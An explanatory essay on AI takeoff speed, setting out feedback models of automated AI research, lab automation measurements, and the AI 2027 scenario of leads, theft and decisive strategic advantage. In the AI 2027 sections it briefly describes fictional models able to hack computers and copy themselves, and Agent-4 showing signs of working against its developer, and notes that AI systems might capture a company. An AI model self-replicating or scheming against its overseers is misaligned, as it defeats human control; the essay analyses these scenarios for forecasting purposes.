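Doubling the quality of the software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but AI works twice as fast because the software is twice as good, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

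If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling needs twice as much effort and takes the same time, so growth is steady. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes three months.

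| *r* | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | First twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 43 months | 160 months | about 270 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 4 days | 10 months | just over 10 months |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold, and twenty about a millionfold. None of these paths contains a jump. When *r* is 2, the software improves 16-fold in about the first eight months, then another 64-fold in a little over two months.

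Whether *r* is slightly above or slightly below 1 matters in theory, because above 1 the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, as Roodman's curve for world output does. It hardly matters over ten doublings, which take 25 months if *r* is 1.07 and 31 months if it is 0.99.

The acceleration is also hard to see at first. With *r* at 1.2, the software is 4.4 times as good after six months and 31 times as good after a year, compared with 4 and 16 times under steady growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a reproduction number, which is like the average number of further fissions in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, but for AI research. A system can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be very fast even below the threshold.

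The speed at the start can therefore matter as much as *r*, because an explosion that eventually slows down might still be very fast for its first year. Suppose automating research makes the first doubling take one month instead of three. Even with *r* at 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months, compared with 15 at the old pace.

### A ceiling on software

No software can get unlimited work out of a fixed number of chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve, because *r* eventually drops below 1 as a system approaches its physical limits.

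The ceiling determines how big an explosion gets, while *r* and the first doubling time determine how fast it goes. In the simplest version, software improves at the rates in the table until it reaches the ceiling, then stops improving. If *r* is 2 and the ceiling is four doublings away, software improves 16-fold in less than eight months. If *r* is 1.2 and the ceiling is twenty doublings away, it improves a millionfold in just over two years.

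When *r* is high, raising the ceiling on software progress adds almost no time to the explosion. If *r* is 2, moving the ceiling from ten doublings to twenty makes the final software a thousand times better and the explosion about nine days longer. In reality *r* would probably fall gradually on the way to the ceiling, so the last doublings would take longer than this calculation implies. Nobody could predict where an explosion would end from its initial speed alone, even with a perfect measurement of that speed.

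### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive economic growth, published a more detailed model in 2023. In this model, AI can also improve chips, and investment can grow as AI becomes more valuable. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, define effective compute as the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. A system can do more tasks as its effective compute increases.

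Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2022, to AI that could do all of them. This time equals the gap in difficulty between developing the two systems, divided by the speed at which developers cross it.

| Case | Difficulty gap | Growth in effective compute | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 factors of ten | 1.3 factors of ten a year | about 3 years |
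| Aggressive | 1 factor of ten | 2 factors of ten a year | about 6 months |
| Conservative | 8 factors of ten | 0.5 factors of ten a year | about 16 years |

Over the previous decade, the effective compute of the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year. Rising spending contributed about half of this, better algorithms 40% and cheaper chips 10%. Davidson expected spending to grow more slowly during takeoff but expected AI to make algorithms improve about twice as fast. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

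The difficulty gap is harder to estimate. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, so perhaps ten times as much effective compute could take AI from doing few human tasks to doing all of them. But machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to do the rest. If AI does its first 20% of tasks by relying on its particular strengths, the remaining tasks could be far harder.

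Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than three months, 25% to less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten. He warned that these numbers were not robust. They depend heavily on how much computation AGI needs, for which his median estimate was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms. With a median of 10³¹, the chance of a takeoff of less than a year would rise from 25% to about 40%.

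He also gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of less than a year if AI progress is continuous, because the gap might be small, and AI, spending and better algorithms might all be speeding up progress by the time anyone starts to cross it. His model therefore supports Christiano's expectation of no sudden jump, but it also gives a substantial probability to a change faster than governments could easily follow.

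If AI does what people intend, he also expected its impact to grow more slowly than its abilities. About ten years would pass between its actual use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%, because companies adopt technology slowly and workers and governments may resist. AI laboratories would probably adopt their own systems much sooner, and the feedback loop depends on those systems.

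### How quick and how big

Researchers estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every year and software doubles every nine months, *r* is about 1.3. Davidson and colleagues list estimates of 1.4 for programs that label images, 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) and 3.5 for some general problem solvers. These estimates count only efficiency gains, meaning the same result with less computing. Better software also makes AI more capable, and including this raises the estimates, while accounting for the limited supply of computers for experiments lowers them.

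Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They simulated many explosions, varying the initial speed-up, the ceiling and *r*. They concluded that an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, but was unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years into that time. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, three years of progress would be 45 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

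The weakest part of this estimate is the ceiling, which is how much more efficient than a human brain AI software could become. The researchers asked various people for this figure and had reviewers check the answers. In the discussion under the paper, one author agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows. A wider range would raise the estimated probability of the most dramatic explosions.

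Davidson and colleagues also considered two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more chips. Assuming that people do nothing to slow the loops, they gave a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself, 65% for the chip design loop and 80% for the chip production loop. Because the values of *r* add up, all the loops together have about a 90% chance of accelerating.

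The hardware loops are slower because they require building factories. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes this as the main difference between a fast and a slow takeoff. On the fast view, AI reaches extreme ability within months through software alone, with little visible change in the physical world. On the slow view, acceleration has to wait until AI has automated the whole chain of physical production, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years.

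Forecasters were more cautious about acceleration in the near future. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. Their caution partly reflects doubt that AI will be able to do all the research by then, whereas the estimates of *r* assume that it can.

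### Whether experiments would be the bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models it released. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips might have plenty of ideas but too little computing power to test them.

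Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on thinking and coding and 60% on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding instantaneous, the project runs only 1.67 times as fast. The simple model leaves out this limit because it assumes that twice as much AI labour always produces twice as much research.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered the objections that limited computing power for experiments would slow progress and that training a new system from scratch takes months. They answered that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past. If this continues, each round of progress will allow more experiments on the same chips and shorten training.

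This answer works if researchers can learn what they need from small models or from models of a fixed ability. If they must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best one, better algorithms make each experiment produce a better model but do not allow more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that size matters. Hans Gundlach and others studied gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and could account for about a 6,900-fold improvement. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for changes that help at any scale.

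If that pattern continues, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of ways to use its new algorithms. But researchers may have found methods for large models because their supply of chips kept growing. If they expected no more chips, they might look for different improvements.

Direct evidence on whether labour can replace experiments is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, and their results ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a proper test, in which a laboratory gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing, but they admit that this would be expensive.

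### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI are both necessary

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks.

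If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can't keep speeding up research, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 2,000 more can at most triple its research, even if AI can do every task.

Greater efficiency alone is not enough for a software intelligence explosion, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well some research tasks can substitute for others, AI that can do half of all tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, however efficient it becomes. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits its speed.

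Tadepalli tests each condition with a number like *r*, which must be above 1 for the condition to hold. For efficiency, he estimates that the computing needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. These rates give a value of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. Longer tasks are rarer in METR's collection, following a regular pattern, and he uses this pattern to calculate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that people still had to do. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to more computing power, which would not grow in a software explosion. His central estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

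Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges and the data are too poor to support a precise figure.

In the simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons, which attract far more attention, would remove almost none. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

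A government wanting to prevent an explosion could therefore concentrate on efficiency. In the model, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would be enough. But the error in that estimate is many times larger than 6%, so a government can learn little from it.

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the objection about bottlenecks applies to his model as much as to the simple one. He also never lets AI do every task. If AI became far better than any human at choosing what to study, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Leaving out computing power makes an explosion look too likely, while the other two simplifications could make it look too unlikely.

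### Feedback at about 9%, against a threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much AI ability improves when software does, and how much research effort grows when AI ability improves. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without additional staff or chips.

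They take the first factor as about 1, because algorithms and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. They estimate the second at 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index, using Epoch's data. The third must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Their estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey for the Mythos system card, in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

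In the simple model, an estimate of 9% means that doubling the quality of the software makes research about 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Without more people or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. Laboratories keep adding both, so actual progress has not slowed like this.

The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because the researchers think the engineers overstated the gain and engineering is only part of research. But it could be too low for the present, because it averages over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the first eight points made engineers 1.25 times as productive and the next eight multiplied that by 3.2, the total gain is still fourfold, but the recent return is nearly 16% a point. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near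 future.

They also warn that an acceleration might be only a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing power that process needs, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. Similarly, a feedback loop might produce systems that are superb at mathematics, coding and other easily checked work, while the abilities most of the economy depends on improve much more slowly.

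### What the laboratories report

AI labs' own figures suggest that AI does far more of the research than it did a year ago. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared Claude's choices of the next research step with those of its staff, Claude models released in 2025 chose better half of the time, and Mythos did so 64% of the time. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, though, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey thought that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but a 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

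*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, gives Anthropic's most direct measure of how far AI has automated its research. They divided the company's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. Under human supervision, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

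Anthropic has nonetheless found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, which would mean making two years of progress at the earlier pace in each calendar year. The two findings are compatible, because in Tadepalli's model, AI that can do 26% of research tasks raises research output at most 2.2-fold, even with unlimited chips. If more work on one task can't make up for less on another, the limit is 1.35-fold. Chips are scarce and people still supervise Claude's work, so the actual gain should be well below either limit.

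The 26% figure can also be used to check Tadepalli's estimate of capability. By Anthropic's measure, the share of work that Claude does not lead fell by about a quarter in six months, or about 45% a year. Tadepalli's method, which is based on time horizons, implies that the share only people can do falls by more than 90% a year. Putting Anthropic's slower rate into his formula gives capability returns of about 0.8, too low for an explosion. Six months is a short period, and a company may take a while to hand over work that its AI can already do. Still, the slower rate is a reason to doubt that capability is as far above the threshold as his central estimate suggests.

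Davidson's 2023 model also estimated progress from the point when AI could do 20% of AI research, rather than 20% of the whole economy's tasks. From that point, Davidson gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research within one year, 30% within three years and 70% within ten. If leading 26% of the work counts as doing it, AI has already reached the 20% point at Anthropic.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies do not usually increase spending that quickly on something useless, so this is good evidence that OpenAI finds its coding systems valuable. But Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's chart of its models' results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the systems could be writing a great deal of routine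 code while people still have to do the difficult parts of research. OpenAI would then be close to the case in which efficiency grows quickly and capability does not.

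## The AI 2027 scenario: a lead of months during rapid progress

The models in the previous section mostly describe one developer working alone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) puts a similar feedback loop into a world with rivals, spies and governments. The scenario runs month by month from AI that helps with coding to superintelligence in December 2027. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and the best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

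The authors extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from over 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading AI 2027 as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance that events move faster. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to prepare, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

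### From 1.5 to 50 times the normal speed

AI 2027 describes each stage by how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms. A speed-up of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure accounts for the time experiments take.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed-up | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
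| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | The public, once rivals have matched the previous model |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nobody, until China steals it in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Nobody; a weaker version goes on sale in July |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Nobody |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved further | 25 | Close allies, through a few isolated copies |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Nobody; the public learns of it from a leak in October |

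OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model could hack into other computers and copy itself there, but the company also wants to concentrate on its own research. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. OpenBrain does not tell the British government's testers about Agent-2, because it promised to show them models before deployment and counts only external release as deployment.

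In AI 2027, the rate of progress rises repeatedly, but no single invention produces an enormous gain. The clearest example is Agent-3, which can do any coding task as well as the best human engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the speed-up in algorithmic progress rises only from 3x to 4x, because OpenBrain still has to run experiments and choose which ones to run.

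Later speed-ups depend on getting much more out of each experiment. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how AI might reach a speed-up of 2,500. It could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power for each. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. A speed-up of 50 needs much less, for example fivefold gains in the first two and no wasted runs, but that is still three large improvements within months. *AI 2027* says that progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than its scenario describes.

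### What a two-month lag is worth

When speed-ups are this large, a short lag amounts to a lot of progress. If OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 times as fast as normal, a rival two months behind lacks 100 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. But better algorithms supply only about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed in the scenario, so speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of *m* makes overall progress about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast.

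| Speed-up in algorithms | Two-month lag, algorithms only | Two-month lag, all progress | Six-month lag, all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| 25 | 50 | 26 | 78 |
| 50 | 100 | 51 | 153 |

The last three columns show months of progress at the speed of human researchers without AI. At a speed-up of 50, a two-month lag equals more than four years of this progress, and a six-month lag equals nearly thirteen.

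These figures are too high while the speed-up is still rising, because the lead is the progress the leader made over the previous two months, when it was moving more slowly. OpenBrain's speed-up rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so the company makes between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic progress in those two months.

In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its speed-up is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. AI 2027 describes DeepCent as going at half OpenBrain's pace. This doesn't by itself mean that DeepCent is falling further behind, because when progress is accelerating, a rival that follows the same path two months later is always slower at any given moment. DeepCent's handicap is that it has 10% of the world's AI computing power while OpenBrain has 20%, so it may be unable to follow the same path in the same time.

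A limit on how much algorithms can improve would also make a large lead temporary. In the authors' example, if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI making progress 100 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days, and AI making progress 50 times as fast would run out after five to ten weeks. A rival two months behind would reach the same limit two months later, ending the lead unless the leader had already used it to do something irreversible or had found a new approach with more room for improvement.

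### The authors' grades for 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, whose *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. METR's 80% time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the scenario's published curve, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model that reaches full coding automation in 2027.

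Two of the wrong predictions matter for leads. The top American companies were closer together than predicted, with a lead of zero to two months instead of three to nine. AI was also speeding up research less than AI 2027 had estimated. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that METR's experiment with experienced programmers had not yet come out when they wrote the scenario, so their figure for early 2025 was too high. Their revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast in 2026, as in the scenario, a two-month lead would be worth three months of algorithmic progress at the pace without AI.

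In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace the scenario predicted. Some of the rise may come from a change in method, because the new estimate leaves out the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow. The group put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months on Epoch AI's index, close to its forecast of six. But as far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI companies' work into one national project, a process that begins in mid-2026 in the scenario.

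The group's expected dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, partly because the group now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. A few months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The August update allows two rough checks on that date. At 75% of the scenario's pace, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo's other method starts from his guess that AI now makes coding twice as fast. He assumes that this multiplier minus 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The multiplier minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so full automation would arrive in spring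 2028.

### Outgrowing everyone else combined

Hanson had long argued that no single project could get as far ahead of the rest of the world as OpenBrain does. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he criticised a graph of Bostrom's in which one AI project's ability rises past two flat lines, one for a single person and one for humanity. The lines can be flat only if everyone else's tools stop improving and the project shares nothing, but Hanson expected the rest of the world to keep innovating. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, other developers benefit nearly as much as the project does. To take over the world, the project would have to improve faster than all the other developers combined.

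Secrecy also has disadvantages for an AI project. A project that sells its improvements earns money for the next round of research and can buy or trade for what others have learned. A secret project stops others from building on its gains, but it gives up that revenue. It can still read what others publish, but it has little to offer for what they keep private. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, part of her reading guide to Bostrom, Katja Grace added that before an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from outside the project. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast at that stage.

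Hanson had in mind a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, so his condition is much easier to meet for OpenBrain, which has a fifth of the world's AI computing power. As a crude test, suppose each developer's progress is proportional to its share of computing power multiplied by its speed-up. In August 2027, OpenBrain scores 0.2 × 25 = 5, and DeepCent scores 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the developers with the other 70% of computing power all have AI as good as Agent-2, which gives a speed-up of 3, they score 2.1 in total. OpenBrain then leads everybody else combined by 5 to 3.1. In June, with a speed-up of 10, OpenBrain would have scored 2, and everybody else would have scored 2.4 if they all had AI as good as Agent-2.

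If OpenBrain had sold the improved Agent-3 to everyone in June, the result would have reversed, with the others scoring 8 to its 2. So the reply to Hanson is that the strongest AI systems that do research may never be sold. A company can keep them inside its own laboratory, where they improve the next system, and the feedback that he expected everyone to share then mostly benefits one developer. The company can still earn income by selling an older or weaker model. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than anything its competitors sell.

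Companies have kept their best models for internal use, but only briefly. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. At a speed-up of 1.5, six weeks produce nine weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress, and at 25 they would produce nearly three years of it. One reader of the February grading thought that customers were getting the best coding systems only about a month after the companies that built them. With rivals zero to two months behind, a company that holds back its best model for long may lose customers to them. The reply to Hanson therefore works best once a company already has a comfortable lead, and it does not explain how the company gets one.

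Christiano, in the same discussion, allowed for another exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of them. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming. He also thought that a dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal everyone else's. In *AI 2027*, the American government tightens its control of OpenBrain in October. But it has also drawn up a plan to seize other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

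### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Well before he wrote the scenario, Kokotajlo had argued that one project could come to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) opposed the view that no project could dominate if growth were spread over many of them. On that view, trade and theft would share the gains, and coalitions would form against the leader. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times as fast.

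He argued that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough to dominate one's rivals. If progress is ten to a hundred times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so one AI project might well have one when a soft takeoff begins. If it kept the lead for a few years, it could take over the world. Nobody did so during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to copy ideas and a whole economy to steal them from, while an AI company can hoard its ideas and has to guard them for only a few years.

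In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the step in his argument about keeping the lead, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up on the way to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind pushed both cars equally. The leader then gains a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks a lot.

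Suppose the leader is three years ahead when projects gain 10 ideas a year, so it has 30 ideas that its rival lacks. Progress then becomes ten times as fast, at 100 ideas a year. If nearly all the new ideas are public, the leader is still about 30 ideas ahead, but its rival can now gain that many in less than four months. If every project hoards its ideas and the rival follows the same path, the rival stays three years behind and the lead grows tenfold, to 300 ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

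Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage and that such leads are common. He also thought that a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might gain one, but did not agree that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government, because it might capture one through lobbying and activism, and that AI systems might already have captured the company.

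A commenter asked whether power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". If it does, hoarding matters less than he feared for keeping an absolute lead, but a leader that shares its ideas still gains hardly anything from faster progress. *AI 2027* is close to the case in which projects get no help from outside ideas. By mid-2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's own systems make nearly all of its discoveries, and most of what others publish is no use to it.

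### What lengthens or shortens a lag

Publishing a method shortens a rival's calendar lag, because the rival no longer has to find the idea itself. If everybody publishes, the whole field also progresses faster. Withholding a method seems to have gained developers little time so far. Rivals released a model like OpenAI's o1-preview and matched Mythos on AISI's hardest published test, in each case within four months. Those rivals may have benefited from earlier published work, so these cases show only that keeping the last step secret did not protect a lead for long.

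**Staff movement** affects the lag between companies more than their rate of progress. In the scenario, many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. A new recruit can save a laboratory months of failed experiments by telling it which of several approaches works, but adds only one researcher to its staff. The narrow gaps of 2025 and 2026 would be expected if such knowledge spreads easily, but also if every company made the discoveries independently. As AI takes over more of the research, employees' knowledge should matter more and their labour less.

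Stealing an algorithm shortens the lag, and stealing an AI that does research also speeds up the thief's progress. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1 would let China do research nearly 50% faster, but its spies wait for Agent-2 and copy it from about 25 servers in under two hours. The theft gives DeepCent a better AI but no more chips. DeepCent spends months getting the model to run efficiently, and by August it is again two months behind. In its August 2026 review, AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the security level that the scenario gives OpenBrain in 2026, because neither company was yet secure against AI agents. That level should keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The models themselves might be better protected than the companies as a whole.

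A reader of Kokotajlo's review pointed out that spying and leaks depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. If a theft still takes six months to plan while research goes ten times as fast, the stolen work will be out of date by what used to be five years of progress. Kokotajlo thought this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would be enough to keep the lag from shrinking.

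**Copying from model outputs** means training one AI on the answers of another. It shortens the lag and temporarily speeds up the follower's progress, because learning from good answers is easier than discovering how to produce them. It does little to help the follower overtake the leader, since by itself it teaches only what the leader's model can already do. It also requires access to that model, so if the leader uses a system privately for six weeks, followers must wait six weeks longer to copy it. Copying could explain part of the short lag of open models on Epoch AI's index, but the index doesn't distinguish copying from independent work.

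**Access to computing power** changes a project's rate of progress, and the lag then grows for as long as the rates differ. If two projects start level and one always works at half the other's pace, it is six months behind after one year and twelve months behind after two. AI Futures Project still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. Yet China's lag has not obviously been growing. On AISI's cyber tests, the lag of open models, several of the best of which are Chinese, was if anything shorter in mid-2026 than in 2025. Ideas and open models available to everyone may be offsetting China's shortage of chips. That would fit Kokotajlo's wind analogy, and the effect might end if the leaders stopped selling their best systems.

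A leader that deliberately slows down shortens its rivals' lag by the length of the delay. OpenBrain faces this choice in October 2027. Its safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4 because they have found signs that it is working against the company. DeepCent is two months behind, so a two-month pause would use up the lead. Anthropic's decision not to put Mythos on general sale was a different kind of restraint, since it delayed public access but need not have slowed Anthropic's research.

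The threat of losing can also change what the follower does. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers whether China would accept defeat, attack American data centres or seek a deal if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months earlier. In *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and many co-authors, the two countries open their AI research to each other so that neither feels it has to race, and superintelligence comes later.

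The terms of such a deal would decide what happens to the lag. Suppose the follower is two months behind while both sides have a speed-up of 10, so it lacks 20 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If both cut their speed-up to 2 on the same day, the follower needs ten months to reach the leader's current level. If each side instead slows to 2 when its AI reaches an agreed level of ability, the lag remains two months, but that is now only four months of ordinary progress. A leader would presumably prefer the first arrangement and a follower the second.
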